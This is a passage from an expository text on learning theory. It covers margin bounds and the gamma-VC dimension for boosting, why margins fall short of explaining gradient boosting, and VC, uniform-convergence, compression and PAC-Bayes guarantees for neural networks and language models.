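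For V = 10, γ = 0.1 and m = 1,000,000 examples, V/(γ²m) is 0.001. Ignoring constants, Gao and Zhou's bound multiplies this value by 159, Høgsgaard and Larsen's by 26, and Høgsgaard's by 6.9. The exact rate is still unknown for votes over an infinite class when some margins are small.

### Which labellings a vote can produce with a margin

All these bounds use only the VC dimension of the base class. The γ-VC dimension, which Noga Alon and co-authors introduced in 2021, instead measures votes over the class. It is the largest number of points that votes can label in every possible way with margin at least γ on each point. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, votes can do this exactly when, for every labelling and every weighting of the points, some single voter has correlation at least γ with the labels. That voter's error is at most (1 − γ)/2, so γ is twice the edge in Høgsgaard's definition.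 For γ = 1, the γ-VC dimension is the ordinary VC dimension.

Votes of stumps on a single feature illustrate how a margin limits expressive power. Without a margin requirement, their VC dimension grows with the number of stumps. If an odd number n of points on the line are labeled alternately, a stump classifies at most (n + 1)/2 of them correctly, so its correlation with the labels is at most 1/n. The average margin of a vote is a weighted average of these correlations, so a vote can have margin γ on every point only if n ≤ 1/γ. The γ-VC dimension is therefore at most 1/γ + 1 regardless of the number of stumps, where the extra 1 allows for even n.

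In October 2026, da Cunha, Larsen and Zou proved in *Boosting and the Expressive Power of Simple Weak Learners* that the γ-VC dimension of any class is at most of order V/γ². The proof is a shorter version of step 3 above. If votes can produce every labelling of n points with margin γ, then for any n coin tosses, some voter has correlation at least γ with them, which is impossible when n is much larger than V/γ². Some specially constructed classes attain this order when V is at least of order ln(1/γ).

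For stumps on d features, the γ-VC dimension is much smaller. If d ≤ 1/γ², it is √d/γ up to a logarithmic factor. The upper bound uses a theorem of Spencer and co-authors about balanced colourings. For any n points in d dimensions, some labelling has correlation at most of order (√d · ln n)/n with every stump. If a vote over stumps can produce this labelling with margin γ, n is at most of order (√d/γ) ln(d/γ).

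For the lower bound, da Cunha and colleagues arrange about 1/(2γ√d) blocks of d points each. The feature values in each block form a scaled Hadamard matrix, which has ±1 entries and orthogonal rows before scaling. For any labels and weights, some block has at least an average share of the weight, and because the rows are orthogonal, one of them has correlation at least 2γ with the weighted labels. Since each block has its own scale, an average of four stumps can output half of that row on the block and zero on all other points, so at least one of the four stumps has correlation at least γ.

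With d = 100 features and γ = 0.01, √d/γ is 1,000. These stumps have VC dimension V = 9, so V/γ² is 90,000. The VC dimension understates the effect of the number of features, because V grows only logarithmically with d, while the expressive power of votes with a margin grows in proportion to √d.

Da Cunha and colleagues also find that for axis-parallel rectangles in a fixed number of features, the γ-VC dimension is 1/γ times a power of ln(1/γ). The leaves of a tree with single-feature splits are such rectangles. If a tree with L leaves has correlation γ with the labels, one leaf contributes at least γ/L of it, so some rectangle or constant has correlation at least γ/L. The γ-VC dimension of these trees is therefore at most of order L/γ, up to logarithmic factors, whereas the general bound grows as 1/γ².

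The γ-VC dimension, VC_γ, also determines how much data boosting needs. To reach error ε, any method that must work for every weakly learnable target needs at least order (VC_γ + ln(1/δ))/ε examples. Da Cunha and colleagues show that running AdaBoost on random resamples of the training data and taking a majority vote achieves this bound, with γ replaced by a constant multiple of itself. They don't prove this for a single run of AdaBoost.

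### Gradient boosting in practice

Most boosted trees today come from gradient boosting libraries such as LightGBM and XGBoost. These libraries fit trees with real-valued leaves to the gradient of a loss function and shrink each tree by a learning rate before adding it to the sum. AdaBoost's guarantee does not cover these trees because it depends on AdaBoost's coefficients and on a weak learner that outputs ±1.

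The margin bounds apply to boosted trees because they hold for every vote, regardless of how an algorithm finds it. To use them, we divide each tree's outputs by its largest absolute leaf value, multiply its weight by the same number, and normalise the weights. Every leaf value then lies between −1 and 1, so each tree is a weighted average of trees with the same splits and leaf values of ±1. A learning rate shared by all trees cancels in the normalisation, so it affects the margins only by changing which trees later rounds add.

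But the resulting margins are small. *Margins are Insufficient for Explaining Gradient Boosting* (Grønlund, Kamma and Larsen, 2020) compared LightGBM with AdaBoost after 200 rounds with trees of the same size. On a forest cover data set, LightGBM had a test error of 2.9 percent and a mean margin of 0.028, compared with 3.3 percent and 0.170 for AdaBoost. LightGBM also had the lower test error and the smaller mean margin on the other three data sets. Depth can't explain this the way it did for arc-gv, because LightGBM's trees were deeper on the three large data sets.

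With margins this small, the bounds are vacuous. The trees had 256 leaves, so their VC dimension is at least 256. For a margin of 0.028, V/γ² is then at least 326,000, more than the roughly 248,000 training examples.

Grønlund and colleagues found that most of LightGBM's trees barely change most predictions. After rescaling, only about one in 5,000 outputs exceeded 0.95 in absolute value. Suppose all trees have equal weight, and the first tree classifies an example correctly with output 1 while every later tree outputs 0 on it. The margin after t trees is 1/t, and the classical bounds don't distinguish this from a close vote, although no tree has voted against the label.

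They therefore proved a bound that replaces 1/θ² with the larger of M/θ² and 1/θ, where M measures how far individual trees' outputs typically are from the overall vote. On the forest cover data, M was 0.97 for AdaBoost and 0.025 for LightGBM. If we use the mean margins for θ, the classical penalty 1/θ² is 37 times as large for LightGBM as for AdaBoost (1,276 against 35). The refined penalties are almost equal, at 36 for LightGBM and 34 for AdaBoost.

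This fits the test errors much better, but with the constants from the proof, the refined bound is still far above 1 on this data set. The evidence for the bound is that it ranks two algorithms more plausibly on four data sets. Grønlund and colleagues do not regard this as proof that small outputs explain LightGBM's success.

XGBoost can also penalise large leaf values. *What Functions Does XGBoost Learn?* (Ki and Guntuboyina, 2026) studies regression with a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values of all leaves. The same function can be built by adding trees in many ways, so the paper defines its complexity as the smallest value of this sum that trees of depth at most s can achieve. This complexity again does not depend on the number of trees. If a function has complexity B, no constant term, and y·f(x) ≥ 1 on every training example, then its normalised margins are at least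 1/B, up to an arbitrarily small error.

Ki and Guntuboyina extend the class of finite ensembles to include sums of infinitely many, arbitrarily small trees, and this larger class contains many continuous functions. They prove that every ensemble that minimises XGBoost's objective also minimises the corresponding objective over the larger class, so minimising XGBoost's objective in effect optimises over these functions too. To belong to the larger class, a function must have limited variation, a form of smoothness related to its mixed derivatives, and no interactions among more than s features.

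For functions of bounded complexity, the best achievable squared error with m examples is at most of order

m^(−2/3) · (ln m)^(4(r−1)/3),

where r is the smaller of s and the number of features. The power of m does not get worse with more features, unlike in the earlier bounds for approximating smooth functions. But the logarithmic factor is very large in practice. With XGBoost's default depth of 6 and at least six features, its exponent is 20/3, and without constants the expression falls below 1 only at about 3 × 10¹⁵ examples. Ki and Guntuboyina's lower bound has half this exponent, and at a million examples it is about 0.6, again without constants.

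The analysis also requires a penalty on the absolute values of the leaves, whereas XGBoost penalises their squares by default. Squares do not give a well-defined complexity, because replacing a tree with K copies whose leaf values are 1/K as large divides the penalty by K without changing the function. The results describe exact minimisers of the objective, but XGBoost builds its trees greedily, one after another. Whether the greedy algorithm achieves the same rate is an open problem.

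## What the bounds guarantee about test error

Unlike margin bounds, VC bounds don't depend on a classifier's margins and hold for every classifier in a class. With probability at least 1 − δ, they limit the gap between true and training error to √(2 ln Π(m)/m) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)), where m is the number of training examples and Π(m) is the growth function. We can evaluate this limit for the ReLU network with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 100 units, and for the ensemble of 100 trees with seven single-feature splits each on ten features. Both are binary classifiers, so a limit of 1/2 or more is vacuous because it guarantees nothing better than random guessing.

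Storing each parameter in 32 bits limits the class to a finite number N of members. This gives a second guarantee, that the gap is at most √((ln N + ln(1/δ))/(2m)). The table shows both guarantees for δ = 0.05.

| Model and method | Gap at 60,000 examples | Gap at 10 million examples | Examples needed for a gap of 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, sign patterns | 1.18 | 0.72 | 22.3 million |
| Network, 32-bit parameters | 4.05 | 0.31 | 3.9 million |
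| Ensemble, sign patterns | 0.71 | 0.067 | 129,000 |
| Ensemble, 32-bit parameters | 0.54 | 0.042 | 71,000 |

With 60,000 examples, the size of the MNIST training set, all four guarantees are vacuous. With 10 million, the guarantee is useful for the ensemble and weak for the network. Counting bits gives a tighter guarantee in most rows because the finite-class bound has (ln N)/2 under the square root, while the bound for infinite classes has 2 ln Π(m). This factor of four comes from the imaginary second sample used in the proof for infinite classes.

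If the training error is zero, the finite-class bound improves. A classifier with true error ε gets all m examples right with probability at most e^(−εm), so with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the class that fits all the examples has a true error of at most (ln N + ln(1/δ))/m. At 10 million examples, the bound is 20 percent for the network and 0.35 percent for the ensemble. At 60,000 examples, it is 59 percent for the ensemble.

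Held-out data give far better guarantees, as *Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) points out. If a network has not seen a set of 10,000 test images, we can treat it as a fixed classifier on them. By Hoeffding's inequality, its true error is then at most 1.2 percentage points above its test error with 95 percent confidence, whatever its size. So we don't need a VC bound to certify one trained network if we can spare the labeled data. VC bounds are useful for working out how much data guarantees a small gap between training error and true error before we know the distribution or the outcome of training.

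### The worst case

Every learning method needs a lot of data for a class with a large VC dimension. If the class shatters v points, we can make them equally likely and label them at random, as in the earlier example of students' birthdays. Any method then has an expected error of at least 1/4 after v/2 examples.

For smaller errors, we make most of the points rare. Let v − 1 points share a total probability of 4ε, with the rest on the last point. Then (v − 1)/(8ε) examples include at most half of the rare points on average, and the expected error is at least ε. If the labels are also noisy, a method needs about 1/ε² examples of a point to tell whether its label is 1 with probability 1/2 + ε or 1/2 − ε, so it needs on the order of v/ε² examples in total. These lower bounds match the upper bounds up to logarithmic factors.

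The network's VC dimension is at least 78,400, by a construction like the one for trees with splits in any direction. The first hidden layer can compute a zigzag of one input that crosses 1/2 in 100 places. We put 784 points on the hyperplane at each crossing, as the corners of a simplex. The weights can tilt each linear piece separately, so any subset of its 784 points can lie above 1/2. One unit in the second hidden layer passes the result on.

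If examples are drawn uniformly from these 78,400 points, a sample of 60,000 leaves about 47 percent of them unseen. Every learning method therefore has an expected error of at least 23 percent for some labelling that the network could represent perfectly, so the network needs more data in the worst case. The ensemble's VC dimension is at least 1,800, and the argument with rare points then gives a lower bound of only 0.4 percent on the worst-case expected error. The ensemble's guarantee at 60,000 examples may therefore be vacuous because the bounds are loose.

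Bartlett and colleagues proved a lower bound of order WL log(W/L), so for some larger network architectures, too, no analysis can guarantee a small error under every distribution from far fewer examples than that. A better guarantee needs an assumption about the data, the weights or the training method. For example, AdaBoost's rate does not grow with the number of trees because its analysis assumes a weak learner with edge γ.

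### Random labels

Telgarsky's theorem on random labels, mentioned earlier, applies to any network of (t, α, β) gates with p parameters, l layers and m gates. If the number n of randomly labelled points satisfies

n ≥ 8pl² ln(8emtαβp(l + 1)) + 4 ln(1/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every choice of parameters gets at least a quarter of the labels wrong. (For astronomically small δ, the last term must be larger, because even a single fixed classifier gets fewer than a quarter wrong with probability of about e^(−0.13n).) For the 784-input network, the condition is n ≥ 144 million. The sharper count described earlier lowers this to about 23 million.

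An experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, seems to show the opposite. They trained standard convolutional networks on images with random labels, and the networks easily fitted the labels. The networks also fitted random labels when random noise replaced the images. Explicit regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights, made no qualitative difference.

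The two results are compatible because they concern different amounts of data per parameter. Telgarsky's condition requires at least 30 examples per parameter, even for one layer and one gate. The networks in the experiment had more parameters than examples, which *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) describes as typical of networks in practice.

Zhang and colleagues also showed that a network with one hidden layer and only 2n + d parameters can fit any labels on n points in d dimensions. The network uses d weights to project the points onto a line where they all have different positions. It then places n ReLU units so that each successive point switches on one more unit, which lets us choose the n output weights one after another to produce the desired labels. For 60,000 images with 784 pixels each, this takes 120,784 parameters.

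The experiment rules out any explanation of low test error that depends only on the architecture, the inputs and the number of examples. All three are the same for real and random labels, yet a network trained on random labels can do no better than guessing on new data. If a class can fit more than half of all labellings of n points, its VC dimension is at least n/2 by the Sauer–Shelah lemma, so bounds based on counting labellings are vacuous at this sample size.

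The experiment does not contradict the VC bounds, which guarantee nothing about test error with so little data. It also does not show whether training on real labels produces only a small subset of the possible networks. If so, a uniform bound over that subset might give a useful guarantee.

### Norms and margins

Norm-based bounds are an attempt to describe such a subset by the size of the weights. They resemble the margin bounds for boosting, in which the weights of a vote add up to 1. A network's weights are not normalised in this way, so multiplying them by a constant can make the margins arbitrarily large. Norm-based bounds therefore compare the margins with how strongly the network can amplify its inputs.

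The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. For a ReLU network of depth d and width h, and inputs of length at most B, a bound by Neyshabur and co-authors adds a term of order

(B·d·√h / (γ√m)) · (product of the layers' spectral norms) · (distance of the weights from their initial values)

to the fraction of training examples with margin at most γ. Here the distance is relative to the layers' norms, and the formula omits logarithmic factors. The bound is small only if training keeps the weights small and still achieves large margins.

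Bounds based on spectral norms can grow with more training data even as test error falls. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) trained networks of depth 5 and width 1,024 on MNIST until 99 percent of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. As the number of training examples m increased, the test error fell roughly as m^(−0.43), but the product of the spectral norms grew in proportion to m, and the bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68. This happened with one example per training step, and the bounds behaved better with larger batches.

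The bounds can also be extremely large. In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) evaluated a norm-based bound for two networks with test errors of 0.5 and 5.8 percent. The resulting upper bounds on true error were 3 × 10⁸ and 4 × 10²¹ percent, respectively.

### The argument against uniform convergence

Nagarajan and Kolter then asked whether a better description of the trained networks could solve the problem. They considered the smallest possible class, which contains only the classifiers that the training algorithm produces on typical data sets. In some cases, even this class has no useful uniform bound, although every classifier in it has a tiny true error.

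Their simplest example is a linear classifier. An input with label y = ±1 has a signal part 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m, and a noise part with D random coordinates whose variances sum to 32. One step of gradient descent from zero gives signal weights of 2mu and noise weights equal to the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

The classifier is right when y times its output is positive. The signal always contributes 4 to this product. On a new input, the noise contributes a random amount with a standard deviation of 32√(m/D). If D = 1,000m, the standard deviation is about 1, so the classifier is almost always right. On a training example, the weights contain that example's own noise, which adds about 32 to the product.

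If we reverse the noise in every training example and keep the labels, the contribution of about 32 becomes −32, and the classifier misclassifies every reversed example. Because the noise is symmetric, the reversed data set was as likely to be drawn as the original.

A two-sided uniform bound must limit the gap between true and empirical error for every classifier in the class on the same typical data sets. It may fail on a small fraction δ of data sets, but each classifier has its own reversed data set, and together these make up more than that fraction. So if the true errors are at most ε, the bound is at least 1 − ε.

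Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units. They trained it to distinguish points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. Its test error fell as the sample grew. But when they moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified all of them.

The paper states that these results cover only two-sided bounds, which also limit how far the training error can exceed the true error, and training without explicit regularisation. Nagarajan and Kolter show that PAC-Bayes bounds, discussed below, also fail in their examples if we apply them directly to the learned classifier.

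Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, replied that we can apply uniform convergence to a different classifier. They compare the learned classifier with a surrogate from a class that does have a good uniform bound. In the linear example, we could keep the signal weights and set the noise weights to zero. The original can only make a mistake where the surrogate makes one or where the two disagree, so

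true error of the original ≤ true error of the surrogate + probability of disagreement.

Nagarajan and Kolter considered removing the noise weights, but objected that a bound for the simplified classifier does not fully explain why the original works. In the surrogate approach, part of that explanation has to come from the disagreement term. This matters less for certification, because we can measure disagreement on unlabelled data.

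### Compression and PAC-Bayes bounds

A compression bound uses the finite-class argument but charges each classifier for its own description. Before seeing the data, we fix a code in which no codeword is the beginning of another. If a classifier's codeword has K bits, we allow its guarantee to fail with probability δ·2^(−K). These probabilities add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier satisfies

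true error ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2m)).

When a network's description is long, guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.05 between training and test error takes about 140 training examples per bit of the description. This assumes that training finds a network with a short description, and the guarantee covers only the compressed network.

PAC-Bayes bounds instead cover a random network drawn from a distribution Q. We choose a prior distribution P before seeing the data, but Q may depend on the data. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) (the average over Q of ln(Q/P)) replaces the term K ln 2, and ln(2√m/δ) replaces ln(1/δ). If P and Q add Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation σ to a weight, moving the weight's mean by a distance a adds a²/(2σ²) to the divergence. The bound is therefore small if training moves the weights little or if the network still works when we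 add a lot of noise to them.

Bazinet and colleagues used such bounds to limit the errors of surrogate models, then measured how often the surrogates disagreed with the ordinary networks they stood in for. The table gives the resulting upper limits on the ordinary networks' errors, with 99 percent confidence. CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

| Basis of the guarantee | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
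|---|---|---|
| Compressed surrogate | 3.5% | 35.1% |
| PAC-Bayes surrogate | 4.8% | 28.1% |
| Surrogate trained on a random subset | 1.8% | 17.4% |
| Test error of the original network | 0.5% | 5.8% |

The compressed surrogates were networks trained on part of the data, plus a correction of roughly 40 bytes fitted to the rest. Only the correction counts towards K, because the networks were trained without the data used to fit it. On CIFAR-10, the correction barely improved the network. The random-subset surrogates gave the best results because the rest of the labelled data served as a test set. Much of the improvement over norm-based bounds therefore comes from holding data back, and the table is less informative about why training on all the data works.

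Some PAC-Bayes bounds avoid the penalty for each weight. In October 2026, *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* reported a bound that compares distributions over data instead of over weights. For deep convolutional networks with test errors of 0.8 to 1.0 percent, it guaranteed errors of at most 8.8 to 9.4 percent. In the same experiments, classical PAC-Bayes bounds were vacuous for networks with 100,000 or more parameters.

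### Language models

Language models have more favourable ratios of data to parameters than their size suggests. A common rule for using computing power optimally is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, which at 3 bits per parameter is 0.15 bits per token. By comparison, the 784-input network with 32-bit parameters and 60,000 examples has 47 bits per example.

However, the tokens in a document are not independent, and models have far more parameters than there are documents. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, therefore treat each token as a new draw given the text before it. In their worked example, the loss can exceed the training loss of about 2 nats per token by at most 1.8. The resulting guarantee of about 3.8 nats is far from vacuous, since guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of about 10.8.

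Finzi and colleagues also evaluated their bound on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, except for the largest model, whose compression failed. The guarantees improved with model size. Compression to 4 bits per parameter reduced accuracy less in larger models, and their losses varied less from token to token. But the bound only covers new next tokens following contexts in the training data. It does not cover new documents or the quality of generated text.

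Another approach counts the internal features a model uses instead of its parameters. With 200,000 calibration samples, *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) obtained loss bounds of 14.8 bits for GPT-2 Small and 13.6 bits for Gemma-2B. These bounds are non-vacuous, since random guessing has losses of 15.6 and 18.0 bits, but they are about twice the measured losses of 7.4 and 6.4 bits.

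The most useful guarantees so far concern fine-tuning, where the code only has to describe the change to an existing model. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) started from Qwen3.5-4B, a model with four billion parameters. They trained a large update by rewarding correct answers, trained a much smaller update to imitate the result, and rounded the smaller update's numbers to five levels. Because the model chooses tokens at random, they treated the random numbers used to make those choices as part of each example.

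The guaranteed accuracy was within 6 to 11 percent of the small update's measured accuracy on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, with about 440,000 to 2.5 million training tasks for each. It exceeded the original model's accuracy by 9 to 51 percent, so the bound shows that the improvement carries over to new tasks from the same source. The bound assumes that the original model was fixed independently of the training tasks. This is hard to verify when the tasks are public and may have been in its pretraining data. Zhu and colleagues note that nobody has shown that updates to much larger models can be compressed this far without losing accuracy.

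### Where VC bounds remain useful

VC bounds work well for small models with plenty of data. For a single tree with three full levels of splits on ten features, the earlier count of labellings implies, with 95 percent confidence, that the true error is at most 6.2 percentage points above the training error at 60,000 examples and at most 1.7 points above it at a million. This holds even if we try every such tree and keep the best one, and it requires no held-out data.

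The bounds can also be used to compare how much data different architectures need in the worst case. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* uses them to show that a longer context adds little to the amount of data that hard attention needs in the worst case. Such comparisons need lower bounds as well as upper bounds, so the huge upper bound for sigmoid networks does not show that they need more data than ReLU networks. A larger VC dimension also does not imply a larger test error in practice. Wider networks have a larger VC dimension but often do better on new data.

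VC guarantees hold for any distribution but, like compression and PAC-Bayes bounds, they require new data to come from the same distribution as the training data. If the probability of every event changes by at most τ, the true error can rise by at most τ. Without such a limit, a classifier guaranteed to have zero error on the original distribution can be wrong on every new input. If labelled examples from the new distribution are available, we can test the classifier on them, and the size of the class it was chosen from no longer matters.
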